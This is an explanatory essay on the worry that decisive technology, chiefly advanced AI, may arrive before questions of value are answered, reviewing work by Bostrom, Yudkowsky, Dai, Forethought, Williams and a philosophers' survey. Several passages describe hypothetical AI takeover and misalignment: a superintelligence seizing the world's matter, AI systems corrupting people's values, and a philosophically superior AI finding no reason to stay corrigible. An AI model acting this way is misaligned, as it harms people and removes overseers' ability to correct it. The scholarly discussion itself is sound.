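# The risk that powerful technology arrives before questions of value are answered

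## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Some technologies could determine what happens in the world, and who benefits, for a very long time. The example that writers on the subject discuss most is advanced artificial intelligence. They worry that people may build such a technology before working out what they ought to do with it and whose goals ought to count.

Suppose a company of a few hundred people builds the first AI system that outperforms humans at nearly everything, including political strategy and weapons design, before anyone else has anything comparable. The engineers are decent people, but they have spent ten years making the system capable and obedient, and have discussed what it should do mostly in casual conversation. They tell it to keep the peace, cure diseases, make everyone prosperous and stop anyone else from building a rival, and it does. Nobody in the company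 has asked whether animals should share in the prosperity, how much say people in other countries should have, or whether the next generation may undo the arrangement, and with no rival left, nobody can make them consider these questions.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a simple version of this case, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. The world that follows may reflect "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". For this to happen, he wrote, the system has to arise suddenly and become powerful enough to take over the world. Neither is certain, and if several groups build comparable systems at about the same time, no single group can decide alone.

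### The basic terms

A *value question* is a question about what is good, right or fair, or about whose interests count, and facts alone do not settle it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Which box holds the diamond is a factual question, so opening both boxes would settle it.

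Suppose humanity passes smoothly to a far more advanced civilisation, but the change takes eighty years, so almost everyone now alive dies first. While defining his subject, Bostrom ran into the question of whether this would be a catastrophe, and he left it open. Two people could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about the answer, because it depends on whether the good of people alive today carries special weight. Bostrom also conceded that nobody can tell which futures fall far short of the desirable without knowing what is desirable. This is a difficulty for the whole subject, since we need some answers to value questions just to say how bad it would be to lack the rest. Bostrom responded by looking for scenarios that would count as bad on most reasonable views.

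A *volitional entity* is any being with goals of its own. People now alive clearly qualify. People not yet born will have goals too, although nobody can consult them. Many animals arguably qualify as well, and Yudkowsky included keeping chimpanzees in cages on a list of normal practices that later generations might look back on with horror. Digital minds are the most speculative members, since nobody knows whether they will exist. One kind is what Bostrom calls an upload, a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that, if the process succeeded, would preserve that person's values and consciousness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay by the researcher Brian Tomasik, gives a more disturbing example, violent video games that sell because the enemies in them are conscious. Calling a being a volitional entity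 doesn't settle how much its goals weigh against anyone else's, which is another question of value.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Fred's boxes show why the definition has to cover intentions as well as orders. A machine that hands Fred box A follows his order but doesn't get him the diamond. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But the definition leaves open whether the intended aims are good. A system that found every dissident in a country for its dictator, exactly as he intended, would be aligned with him. Some people use the word more loosely, for AI that behaves well in general. The narrow sense is more useful because the engineering and the aims can go wrong separately.

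A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from doing science to planning a war. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) points out that the word can mislead, because people associate intelligence with other good qualities and so half expect a very intelligent machine to be wise or modest as well. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might turn out more moral than humans, citing as partial evidence the correlation between criminality and low IQ. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that IQ measures human minds in human societies, and that whatever explains the correlation there need not hold for a machine. They prefer the term "machine superoptimizer", meaning something very good at reaching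 its goals, whatever these are. If the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, greater skill at making them will not make the machine stop at some number. Their reply removes one reason for assuming that a superintelligence would have good goals, though it does not prove that the goals would be bad.

*Lock-in* is a state in which certain values or rulers hold power so firmly that later change is very unlikely. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He classed the outcome as permanent if a religious or ecological movement came to dominate the world and then used advanced surveillance or mind control to make itself safe from revolt. The second regime might well be milder to live under, but nobody could get rid of it. A single world authority does not have to amount to lock-in. Bostrom uses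 the word "singleton" for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level. A democratic world government, with very different groups living under it, could be a singleton and might still change its values.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe a thought experiment that combines a value question with lock-in. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them literally, throughout the universe, until the end of time, and nobody can take them back. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the same blissful moment in a loop. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it could do so by painlessly killing everyone. If you have no answer after fifty years, it adopts the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone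 happens to state to it. Their point is that several thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced a theory one would dare to hand over. The thought experiment is not evidence of how likely such a situation is. Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate that the genie is literal and refuses to reconsider, and a real AI system might have neither trait.

### Two versions of the worry

In the first version, AI arrives before anyone can align it with any chosen aim. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone trains a system to make humans smile, and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In such a case, Yudkowsky writes, the designers' intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome".

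In the second version, alignment works and the system does what its makers mean, but they never examined their aims, or the aims belong to a few people and leave out everyone else. Examples include the company in the opening example and the robots in *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story Yudkowsky cites. The robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but leave no room for liberty.

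Unexamined aims are often narrow too, but not always. A ruler may have thought carefully about his aims and still serve only himself, while a large majority of humanity might agree on something that hardly anyone has thought through. Yudkowsky was concerned about both failures. He held that the programmers of a powerful AI are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also questioned unexamined majority views, recalling that people still living could remember when black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus, and asking whether his own generation might look just as barbarous before long.

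Most of what follows concerns the second version, which would remain even if the first were solved. A better alignment method makes a system pursue its given aim more faithfully, but it does not test whether the aim is good. Solving the first problem makes the second pressing, because who built the system and how far they have thought matter much more once somebody can steer it. Yudkowsky separated three tasks: keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself, designing a framework for those goals that does not wipe out the human species by accident, and choosing "something nice to do with the AI". A project that manages the first two tasks can still fail at the third. He compared this with revolutions, saying that few succeed and that most of those that do then go wrong over what comes after.

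Yudkowsky did not think this was the most urgent task, though. He thought the accident-proof framework was the hard part, and that arguing about aims was easy, fun and distracting, like planning the victory party before there is any prospect of a victory. He added that people careless enough to pick foolish aims would mostly botch the engineering too, so the second kind of failure would seldom happen. This is a real objection to spending much effort on the second version of the worry. It is strongest if the builders are amateurs, the "meddling dabblers" he had in mind. It is weaker if they are large and competent organisations, because an organisation can be very good at engineering and still have poor judgement about whose interests count.

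The border between the two versions is also somewhat blurred. If the person who told the genie to "maximise pleasure" wanted something richer than a universe full of blissful little minds, the genie misread them, and this is a failure of alignment. If they wanted exactly that, the genie succeeded and the fault lies in the aim. On hard enough questions, it is doubtful that the person has any intention to match. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what the code of a good AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Engineers can't look up what Fred intends, so somebody has to decide which of the possible later Freds to listen to, which is a value question.

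The second version doesn't depend on a single machine taking over either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. The paper treats an AI takeover as only one of a range of resulting challenges. Even if every AI system did as its users intended, people might have to settle in months questions that earlier generations had decades to argue about.

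### How the idea developed

The general complaint is older than the literature on superintelligence. Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Knowledge* traces its best-known form to page 281 of *Isaac Asimov's Book of Science and Nature Quotations* (1988), where Asimov says the saddest aspect of life at present is that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". In this remark, Asimov identifies the gap between power and judgement but does not mention AI or suggest that the gap might do permanent damage.

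Bostrom introduced the idea of permanence in a paper he drafted in 2001 and published in March 2002. He defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This definition groups extinction with a future that everyone survives but that a few people's mistaken convictions have permanently shaped. Bostrom also proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and he listed superintelligence among those worth having early because it could help against other dangers.

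In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed basing an AI's aims on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He treated the choice of aims as a distinct problem, which the AI's programmers have no special right to settle.

In their chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that a good outcome appears to depend on solving certain problems in value theory before the first such AI exists. They recommend "differential intellectual progress", which means giving intellectual work that lowers risk priority over work that raises it. The research group Convergence Analysis quotes this passage, and a note by Muehlhauser, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, shows that a preprint of the chapter was online by 31 March 2012.

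Tomasik adopted their term in his essay, which he first wrote on 23 October 2013 and last updated in December 2015. Its introduction opens with Asimov's remark. He widened the concern to the prospects of many value systems, including his own, which prioritizes reducing suffering, and he looked for remedies in wider society as well as in AI research.

In a short post, *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, argues that steering humanity's future well requires solving many philosophical problems besides AI safety, and that none of the routes he lists for getting them solved is easy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a later conversation with Fin Moorhouse, discusses the related possibility that the most advanced AI systems' competence in philosophy and strategy will lag dangerously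 behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The gap Asimov described was between science and society, but this one could exist within a single AI system.

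## How does the argument run, and which premises can be denied?

The argument has four premises:

1. How good the future is depends on value questions that are hard to answer.
2. Technology that gives control over the future may arrive before the answers do.
3. What people decide with that technology will be hard to undo.
4. Whoever decides will act on the values they hold at the time.

Therefore, those who decide may ignore the goals of many beings for good.

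The last step has a small gap. People can be badly wrong about what is good and still give every being a share in it, so we have to add that some of their mistakes will be about whose interests count. This is easy to believe, because animals and people not yet born can't speak up while someone else is deciding. The word "may" also means that someone could accept all four premises and still think the danger small.

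### Are the value questions hard, and do they matter?

One can deny the first premise and still accept that philosophers disagree about nearly everything. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a view they call "easygoing liberalism". An easygoing liberal wants people to live the lives they choose and doesn't much mind what they choose, so wealth and personal freedom are almost enough. In the world that fits this view, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. If such a world is close to the best we could reach, and ordinary progress leads there, we don't need to settle the hard questions of value first.

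Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this view is not obviously wrong. On their measure, a future has more than half the value of the best feasible one if you would rather have it for certain than take a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and early extinction. Plenty of people would choose the happy world over that gamble. But they think a single flaw, which the inhabitants might never notice, can remove most of a world's value. Its people might own digital minds as we own software and give those minds far worse lives than they could have had. Or they might fill the world with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships, which is close to ideal on one theory of wellbeing and close to worthless on another.

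The happy world, as described, also depends on answers to several questions of value. To let people do anything that does not harm others, somebody has to decide who counts as "others". The world described also has almost no suffering among animals and digital minds, which wealth alone does not guarantee.

William_S raised a milder objection in a comment on Dai's post about the argument from philosophical difficulty, suggesting that a "pretty good" future might take little philosophy and that only the best possible future takes a great deal. Dai replied that there is a significant chance of this, but that anyone trying to minimise existential risk should not rely on it. William_S then accepted that more work on philosophy is worthwhile because so much value is at stake, but did not accept that a pretty good future is doomed without it. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*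 contains a similar concession, that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow.

William_S seems to be right about the people who get to enjoy the pretty good future. But the argument's conclusion is mainly about everyone else, and a society can be very pleasant for its citizens while ignoring all the beings it does not count as citizens.

### Will the technology come before the answers?

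In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages developed technology so fast that they came close to building general AI. He grants that their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not by as much as ours have in the centuries since. They would have had less understanding, cruder philosophy, and worse political structures and social norms, so they would have made worse decisions about the AI. A king and his bishops who finished such a system in 1250 would presumably have told it to defend their faith and preserve serfdom, and would have believed this was right.

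The example supports two of the premises. People can build a powerful machine without settling ethics first, so it can come early, and they can only give it the values of their own century. Tomasik compares societies to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. His argument does not require wisdom to stand still during fast growth, because it concerns how much wisdom people gain for each step in wealth or technology. If doubling the speed of growth also doubled the speed at which people became wiser, the medieval builders would have been as wise as we are by the time they reached AI. The example therefore assumes that some kinds of wisdom take time, however rich people are.

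The medieval example is weaker as evidence that waiting makes things better. Modern readers find the medieval AI frightening because they prefer modern values, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that this is unsurprising, since the history that produced those values also shaped the readers. A medieval bishop who saw the present would find most of the world following what he considered the wrong faith, or none, and he might well wish that his contemporaries had finished the AI. Tomasik calls the arc of history "almost monotonic" toward improvement in wisdom, politics and social norms. But his own priority is to reduce suffering, and by that standard there is at least one enormous exception, factory farming. It did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals, according to the Forethought essay.

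Even if moral progress has been real, it could stop. The essay offers several explanations for the spread of liberal values. It may have been luck, in which case a different winner of the Second World War or the Cold War would have left us with more authoritarian values. Industrial economies may reward liberal societies, but they may stop doing so once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values because it makes trade easier and war less likely. None of these causes would keep values improving after advanced AI arrives. Much past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike, but chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

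The medieval example shows that a great deal depends on when somebody decides, which is all the second premise requires. It does not show that deciding later is always better.

Those who deny the premise can say that the technology will also produce the answers. In the thread under Dai's post, a commenter called greylag suggested that progress in AI might make hard philosophical problems much easier. The early examples given were Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played a game of cooperation against each other, and Daniel Dennett's use of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, to think about free will. Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, replied that these had only made existing ideas apparent to more people and had not made the problems easier. Two examples can't settle the question, and much depends on whether AI systems can do philosophy themselves.

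Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in the same thread whether AI caused the problem or only made it more urgent. Dai thought that moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up with technology in a world without AI, but he would still be quite concerned. AI shortens the time available, but the premise does not depend on AI alone.

### Will the decisions be hard to undo?

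A commenter called avturchin suggested getting around the third premise by not acting irreversibly on any philosophical answer. Nobody would fill the universe with blissful minds based on one theory, for example. Different groups would try different answers at different times, much as a person goes through several worldviews in a lifetime. avturchin accepted that this would mean giving up astronomical benefits, but thought it would also prevent astronomical mistakes.

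The proposal is attractive because it shows that permanence is partly a choice. But it works only if everyone who could do something irreversible agrees to it and keeps complying. If one group breaks the agreement, the others need enough power to stop it, and whoever holds that power could use it for other things.

Some choices are also hard to put off. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the first period of space settlement will involve capturing essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us. If the first to arrive may keep what they find, a few people could end up with nearly everything. If everyone agrees to leave space untouched, some environmentalists will be pleased, but people who think a planet full of flourishing lives is better than bare rock will see a terrible waste.

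Dividing the resources equally and letting everyone decide what to do with their share does not solve the problem either. As the commenter Gurkenglas remarked under Dai's post, everyone might then be horrified at what someone else is doing. If my neighbour creates minds to torment them, those minds have no share of their own, even though I still have mine.

People may also stop wanting to reverse a decision, even though they still could. Dai worries about AI systems corrupting people's values, whether or not anyone intends it, and expects that damage done before a safeguard is in place will probably never be repaired. For example, a population skilfully persuaded over years to love its rulers may keep the right to vote them out but never use it.

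These replies make permanent rule plausible enough to worry about, but they don't prove that a ruler would hold on to power for a very long time. How one could do so is a separate question. Of the four premises, permanence is the one people could most directly make false, by agreeing on limits before anyone has the power to ignore them.

### Will those who decide act on the values they hold?

A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay rejected the idea behind the fourth premise, even though the premise seems obvious, since it's hard to see what else people would act on. They thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because under the right conditions he would learn what is truly valuable, come to want it, and largely achieve it. If so, the values he starts with hardly matter, because he will have better ones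 before he makes the important decisions.

The essay considers several reasons for this hope. Much moral disagreement may come from factual disputes or errors in reasoning, and a superintelligent adviser could correct both. Great wealth might also help. Someone who becomes a million times richer soon has most of what he wants for himself, and could then spend nearly all the rest on doing good, even if he cares about it only weakly. Altruists may also save more for later generations than other people do, and so come to control a growing share of the world's wealth.

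But a ruler can choose an AI adviser the way politicians choose human ones, by picking one that shares his outlook and asking it how to get things done. The essay distinguishes between wanting particular things that you believe are good and wanting whatever turns out to be good. Someone who loves his country in the first way may not ask a machine for a theory of what is good, and he will not give up his country's interests if it shows him a better one.

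The evidence on wealth is not encouraging either. The essay puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. The rulers in these scenarios might be far richer, so the comparison is only suggestive. But some selfish wishes can never be satisfied, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. And if the major decisions come soon, patient altruists will not have had time to grow rich.

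Forethought's main argument against the hope begins with the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, the correct view will probably strike most people as weird or even alien, and they may learn it without wanting to act on it, or deliberately avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same view, however long they reflect. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

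This is a good argument against expecting everyone to agree on one detailed ideal, but it is less convincing as an argument that reflection would do nothing for beings whom people now ignore. Two rulers can disagree about the best life for a digital mind and still agree that nobody should torture it. So the hopeful readers may be partly right, provided that those in power are willing to reflect at all. A commenter quoted in the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* is more pessimistic, predicting that people in power would not take the solution to these problems even "on a plate". The person replying is "definitely very worried" about the same thing.

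Competition could make matters worse than the premise assumes. Tomasik points out that an arms race pressures teams to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what they would ideally want and ignores what the other teams want. A team that cares about animals might drop its safeguards for them to save a month, and would then be acting on something worse than its own values.

### Dai's five routes to a good outcome

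Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty comes at the same worry from the other side. He supposes that everything else about AI goes well, and then looks for ways in which people could also get the philosophy right. He first thought of three:

- People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- They solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning, and program this understanding into the AI, which then solves the problems itself.
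- They have the AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or use simulations of humans to solve the problems.

Other people later came up with two more, which made him slightly more optimistic:

- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. Humanity then spends thousands or millions of years on a long reflection, perhaps with help from AI.
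- AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they let their users correct them, change their aims or shut them down. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. This works if there are enough such users and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

Dai expects something to go wrong on the way to each of these, though he doesn't say that any is impossible. His reasons are that human values and judgement are fragile, competitors are in a hurry, and large groups find it hard to coordinate. People must have the answers before they can program them in, and he thinks it fairly likely that finding them will take at least a hundred years. Solving metaphilosophy is also a philosophical problem, so it isn't obviously a shortcut. The plan to learn from humans depends on how well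 AI systems can pick up good philosophical reasoning. A halt would have to hold everywhere, and Dai sees little strategic difference between keeping it up for a century and keeping it up for a million years. He concludes that the target we have to hit with AI is even smaller than it might otherwise appear.

Shmi, the first commenter to object, was suspicious of the list itself. Outside mathematics, Shmi wrote, a claim that something can happen in only so many ways is usually an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others had come up with. He argued that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, this is useful evidence that the problem is difficult.

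Shmi agreed that it was some evidence, and gave an example from physics. After their successes with electromagnetism and the weak force, physicists in the 1950s and 1960s turned to a quantum theory of gravity, and half a century later they had made very little progress. But Shmi also gave an example on the other side. Physicists once found an infinity called the Landau pole that seemed to ruin a whole family of theories, and Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years. The theory of electromagnetism built with this approach became the most precise in physics, although it is still mathematically inconsistent. Shmi suspected that people could likewise make AI go well enough without resolving every philosophical problem.

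Dai's list had already grown from three routes to five, and there may be a sixth. That is a reason to hold the conclusion tentatively, but it doesn't make any of the five routes easier.

Shah defended the route through corrigible AI. He was most optimistic that it would "just work", meaning that alignment would be solved and enough overseers would care about the philosophical questions. Dai asked how such people would protect their values from AI systems that might corrupt them. Shah thought deliberate corruption was an incentive problem that policy could address. He thought careful overseers would warn their AI system about accidental corruption, and a corrigible system would then try to avoid it. The system could hold back any question that might change the overseer's values until it and the overseer had worked out a theory of how this happens.

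Dai then asked whom the AI systems would obey. If companies compete for customers, the systems will have to do what the customers want, so the customers must also be careful and philosophically minded. If the systems obey a small group of overseers, that group will have tremendous power, which may corrupt it. Shah hoped the overseers would hold most of the power, and said he would be quite afraid of powerful AI systems under the democratic control of ordinary users. He agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. By the end he was still optimistic, but had cut the optimism from the opinion he was drafting for his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

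So overseers who care may well be enough, if they are the right people and stay that way. But the future would then depend on the character of a small group, which is the danger described in the fourth premise. Even an overseer who is eager to get philosophy right can also give little weight to people who disagree with him.

*A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* adds that if an AI system has better judgement in philosophy and strategy than the humans it serves, it becomes hard to justify to that system why it should remain corrigible to them. One reader objected that this may rely on thinking of AI systems as natural agents, and engineers might indeed build systems that never look for such a justification.

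### Which premises does the conclusion need?

Suppose that the first premise is false and the value questions are easy. A selfish ruler could know what fairness requires and still keep everything for himself and his friends. Even if philosophers published all the answers ten years before the technology arrived, he could leave them unread. For such a ruler, the conclusion follows whether or not philosophy is difficult, as long as the technology gives him control, nobody can later undo what he does, and he acts on values that leave others out.

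If questions of value are hard, well-meaning people like the engineers in the opening example, and not only selfish people, may shut out beings that deserved a share. Someone who rejects the first premise and thinks the questions are easy would only see a need to keep power away from the selfish. That person still has a reason to worry about who controls the technology, but much less reason to spend money on moral philosophy.

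The third premise is different, because without it nothing happens "for good" and the remaining wrongs are of a kind common in history. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. These arrangements came more from prevailing beliefs than from scarcity, and often even the victims could not see that the arrangements were wrong. Later generations abolished them in many places.

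If people can always undo what their predecessors did with advanced technology, the argument shows only that people may ignore the goals of many beings for a long time, perhaps more thoroughly than any slave-owning society did. The loss would still be permanent for those who died before the mistake was corrected, just as abolition does nothing for a slave who died a century earlier. But the correction would spare later beings, so having the answers before the technology arrives would matter much less.

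## Which value questions are open, and whose goals depend on them?

Slave-owning societies were wrong about who counts morally. Anyone who gains control of a decisive technology will face the same question about animals and perhaps about digital minds. They will also have to decide how much future people matter and how many of them there should be, how people with opposed ideals should divide resources, and how much danger some people may accept on behalf of others.

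### What depends on the answers

Suppose a group asks its AI system to end world hunger as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest plan involves keeping an enormous number of chickens in sheds. Whether the group should approve the plan depends on how much a chicken matters. Being fairly sure that the answer is "not very much" doesn't settle the question, because a small weight multiplied by a huge number can still be large. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) applies this reasoning to pigs. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people every year. But if chickens don't matter at all, a group that rejects the cheapest plan for their sake makes food more expensive for hungry people and helps nobody.

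The same question arises when an operator starts ten thousand copies of an AI system in the morning and deletes them in the evening. If the copies have no experiences and their goals don't matter, deleting them is morally no different from closing browser tabs. If they do have experiences, deleting them may be mass killing, or it may be harmless as long as one copy keeps running.

Suppose the group can settle an empty planet. It could create one billion people with wonderful lives, each with a wellbeing of 90, or ten billion people with good but plainer lives, each with a wellbeing of 30. Someone who adds up wellbeing will choose the larger population, because its total is 300 billion rather than 90 billion. Someone who cares about the average will choose the smaller one. Both rules have ugly consequences. Adding up wellbeing makes a trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living,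 better than either of these populations. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Averaging implies that if everyone alive is in agony, it would be an improvement to create more people whose agony is slightly milder. On a third view, leaving the planet empty is no loss, because never being born wrongs nobody. Human extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it any worse.

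Dividing things fairly is hard even when there is plenty. Imagine that ten thousand people inherit a large island. Nine thousand want towns and music, and a thousand are monks who need silence. If they divide the land equally per person, the monks get a tenth of it and may still hear the music. If each way of life gets half, each monk has nine times as much land as each townsman. If they redivide the land per person each generation, the monks will soon have none because they have no children.

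Even a plan to give every child on the island a good start would favor some values over others. *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher's paper on how human values may change, cites a comparison of Buddhist communities, which usually play down the value of the individual self, with Western liberal communities, which embrace it. A school that taught children to place little value on the individual self would be passing on wisdom by the Buddhist standard but harming them by the liberal one.

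People also care about how much others get. *Meet the Players*, a book chapter on cooperation between people with different values, describes the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a pie and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often refuse a very small share, although it is better than nothing. A technology that made everyone somewhat richer and its owners vastly richer could therefore leave most people feeling wronged.

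Suppose a company has an AI system that would cure diseases that will otherwise kill 200 million people, but has a one per cent chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so someone who counts only the lives of people now alive would switch the system on. If the lives of later generations count too, the possible loss is far larger, and the same calculation may favour leaving it off. Someone who thinks you need a stranger's consent before you gamble with her life would refuse to switch it on even if the odds were much better.

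### How far philosophers disagree

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* on a survey they carried out in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of another 60. The percentages below show how many accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer or give another, so the percentages need not add up to 100.

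| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics? | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| May we eat animals or animal products? | Both 48.0%, products only 26.5%, neither 18.4% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53.2%, getting what one wants 18.6%, good experiences 12.7% |
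| Which political philosophy? | Egalitarianism 44.0%, communitarianism 27.3%, libertarianism 13.4% |
| Which groups have some conscious members? | Cats 88.6%, fish 65.3%, future AI systems 39.2%, flies 34.5%, current AI systems 3.4% |

Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Deontologists start from duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and consequentialists judge actions by their results. No theory has a majority. Virtue ethics still leads among respondents who chose only one theory, with 25 per cent of all respondents.

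Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers didn't ask which beings have moral status or how many people there should be. The closest evidence on moral status is what respondents thought about consciousness and about eating animals. Respondents were almost evenly split on eating animals, and specialists differed little from the rest. About 45 per cent of all respondents reject the practice, compared with 49 per cent of those who specialise in normative ethics.

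Two questions concern what we may do to some people for the sake of others. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, 63 per cent of respondents would divert it onto a track where it kills one. Only 22 per cent would push a man off a bridge to stop it, though the same number would die. The order of the questions also affected the answers. Among those who would not push the man, 84 per cent would divert the trolley if they read the trolley question first, but only 67 per cent if they read the bridge question first. But Bourget and Chalmers found only two clear order effects among the 9,900 ordered pairs of questions they checked.

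Philosophers who disagree about theory can still agree in practice. In the same survey, 75 per cent called capital punishment impermissible and 82 per cent called a first-trimester abortion permissible. But societies have argued about both for a long time. There has been less time to argue about whether future AI systems could be conscious, and no such system to examine. On that question, 39 per cent said yes, 27 per cent said no, and the rest took neither side.

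The survey has obvious limits. More than half the respondents worked in the United States, about 80 per cent described their tradition as analytic, and no question came from non-Western philosophy. Women were less likely to take part than men. Correcting for gender and specialism changed few results by more than three percentage points, but no correction can add the views of people who were not invited, such as Confucian scholars and imams.

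It is also unclear how much weight a majority deserves. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent endorsed theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers, but the specialists may have chosen the field because they already believed. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they are not sure that philosophers converge on it over time. There is little sign of rapid convergence. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points.

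### Slavery, and the mistakes we may be making now

People can take a very long time to correct a moral mistake, even after they have heard the objection. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle knew of people who thought slavery was wrong. Williams writes that some centuries later the Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, while still owning slaves and crucifying people. According to Danaher, the belief that slaves and women were morally inferior declined in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, more than two thousand years after Aristotle, and Williams's parents grew up when people still took racial segregation for granted.

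Americans also came close to making slavery much harder to abolish. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred any later amendment from granting it. Congress had the respectable aim of preventing a civil war. The states never ratified the amendment, and even if they had, later Americans could have discarded the constitution. Williams thinks even the defenders of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they should have recognised that they might be wrong.

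He uses cases like this to argue that we, too, are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that happens on a large scale and involves many members of society. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every society we know of has oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners, or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. Hundreds of generations have believed their values were correct, so it would be quite a coincidence if our generation were the first to be right.

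The objection that the medieval example judges the past by our own values offers little reassurance, because either those values are correct and nearly everyone before us was badly wrong, which shows how easily it happens, or they are incorrect and we are wrong ourselves. A more serious objection is that our situation may differ from the Romans', since we have more science, more freedom to criticise, and a long record of other people's errors. These advantages make a blind spot less likely than it was in Rome, but it is hard to say by how much.

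Williams's other argument rests on the number of moral questions a society can get wrong, rather than on history. Even a society organised exactly as you think best could be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms children, how severely to punish criminals, or what it owes the world's poor or its own descendants. If you are 95 per cent sure of being right on each of 15 independent questions of this kind, your chance of being right on all of them is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that you are catastrophically wrong on at least one.

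The result assumes that the questions are independent. If the possible mistakes exclude each other, as punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently do, the chance of avoiding all of them is lower. With 15 mutually exclusive mistakes at 5 per cent each, it would be 25 per cent. If the mistakes tend to occur together, the chance is higher. Someone whose basic outlook is sound may well be right on most of the list, and in the extreme case where one error brings all the others, the chance of avoiding them all is 95 per cent. Williams mentions that mistakes may exclude each other but doesn't discuss whether they may occur together. He adds that a full list would probably be much longer than 15, and that some items deserve much more than 5 per cent doubt. I would trust the direction of the argument more than the number.

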